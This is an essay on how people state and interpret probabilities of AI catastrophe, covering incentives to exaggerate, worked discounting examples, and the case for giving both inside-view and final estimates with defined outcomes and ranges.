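People who state high probabilities of AI catastrophe know that listeners will discount their numbers. One effective altruist, who puts the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI this century at about 5 percent, describes being persuaded by more worried people's arguments, arriving at a middling estimate, and then lowering it because those people may be caught up in groupthink. This person noticed that the habit gives worried people a reason to state higher numbers, so that the lowered estimate matches what they think is right.

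Suppose a speaker believes the risk is 20 percent, and a listener who starts at 1 percent takes a weighted average of the two figures.

| Weight the listener gives the speaker | Listener's estimate if the speaker says 20% | What the speaker must say to bring the listener to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5% | 39% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 77% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 191%, which is impossible |

Saying 77 percent to the listener who gives a speaker's estimate 25 percent weight works once. When the listener notices the exaggeration and cuts the weight to 10 percent, 77 percent brings them only to 8.6 percent, and the next speaker, who honestly says 20 percent, brings them to just 2.9 percent. Exaggeration therefore harms the honest speaker most, and listeners can no longer tell whether a speaker is very worried or is inflating the number to offset their discounting.

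It isn't clear how often this happens. A reader who replied to the effective altruist agreed that the incentive could exist but saw no sign of people acting on it. The reader wondered whether "5 percent" often just means "can't rule it out". Given how uncertain the subject is, the reader expected honest estimates to span several orders of magnitude, yet hardly anyone says 0.1 percent. Speakers who want officials to take them seriously may instead give a lower number than they believe. Yudkowsky suspects that milder wording about AI risk often reflects what people can say in polite company.

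Listeners can reduce a speaker's incentive to exaggerate by explaining why they discount a claim. A speaker who hears "I give this less weight because it depends on one untested step" can try to support that step, while one who hears "People like you always exaggerate" can only stop talking or give a bigger number.

### When a speaker has two estimates

Muehlhauser, who later joined Open Philanthropy, denies that politeness explains why he sounds more moderate than Yudkowsky. Since 2010 his own model has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under conditions close to today's, it will probably kill everyone or leave them severely disempowered. His final view also considers several reference classes and partly defers to others who have studied the subject. It is more agnostic, and hasn't always put the risk as high as "probably". He thinks he and Yudkowsky differ mainly about how confident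 anyone can be about technologies nobody yet understands. He still wants people who hold the stronger view to argue for it loudly, because he considers lack of political will the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk.

Someone in Muehlhauser's position can mislead an audience by giving only one of his two estimates. If he gave only his own model's estimate, listeners would think he was surer than he is. If he gave only his final view, they wouldn't learn that his own reasoning points to disaster, and they might discount his view for scepticism he had already taken into account. Suppose a speaker's own model gives 60 percent, and he lowers that to 20 in deference to more sceptical colleagues. An official who starts at 1 percent and averages that with the 20 gets 10.5 percent, without realising that the 20 already includes the sceptics' opinions. Averaging with the 60 would have given 30.5.

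To be candid, the speaker should therefore give Lewis's two labelled numbers and also explain what moved the estimate from one to the other, including which reference class and whose opinions were used and how much weight each got. A listener who distrusts those people's opinions can then undo that part of the adjustment. "My own analysis gives 60 percent, but forecasters with good records say about 1 percent and I give them most of the weight" is longer than "20 percent", but it lets the listener see which step to dispute.

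The event being forecast needs to be defined with the same care. Kestin and Soares asked about the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which should give a higher figure than a question that allows for regulation. The 2023 collaboration counted only extinction and near-total collapse. One reader of its results thought that extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction. Two honest speakers who otherwise agree could therefore quote very different numbers because they include different disasters.

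A single number can also hide how little the speaker knows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, possible stars on three others, and none on the remaining two. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. CSET proposes reporting both figures, which it calls "belief" and "plausibility". For AI, a speaker might say that the evidence firmly supports a risk of at least 2 percent and doesn't rule out one of 50 percent. That is more honest than confidently stating 15 percent, though an official who has to set a budget will still ask for a best guess.

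Speakers often have time to give only one figure. Someone advising on a decision should usually give their final estimate, because it takes into account everything they know, including other people's disagreement. In a debate about whether the argument is sound, the figure from the speaker's own model is more useful. In both cases, the speaker should say which figure they are giving, and give the other if asked.
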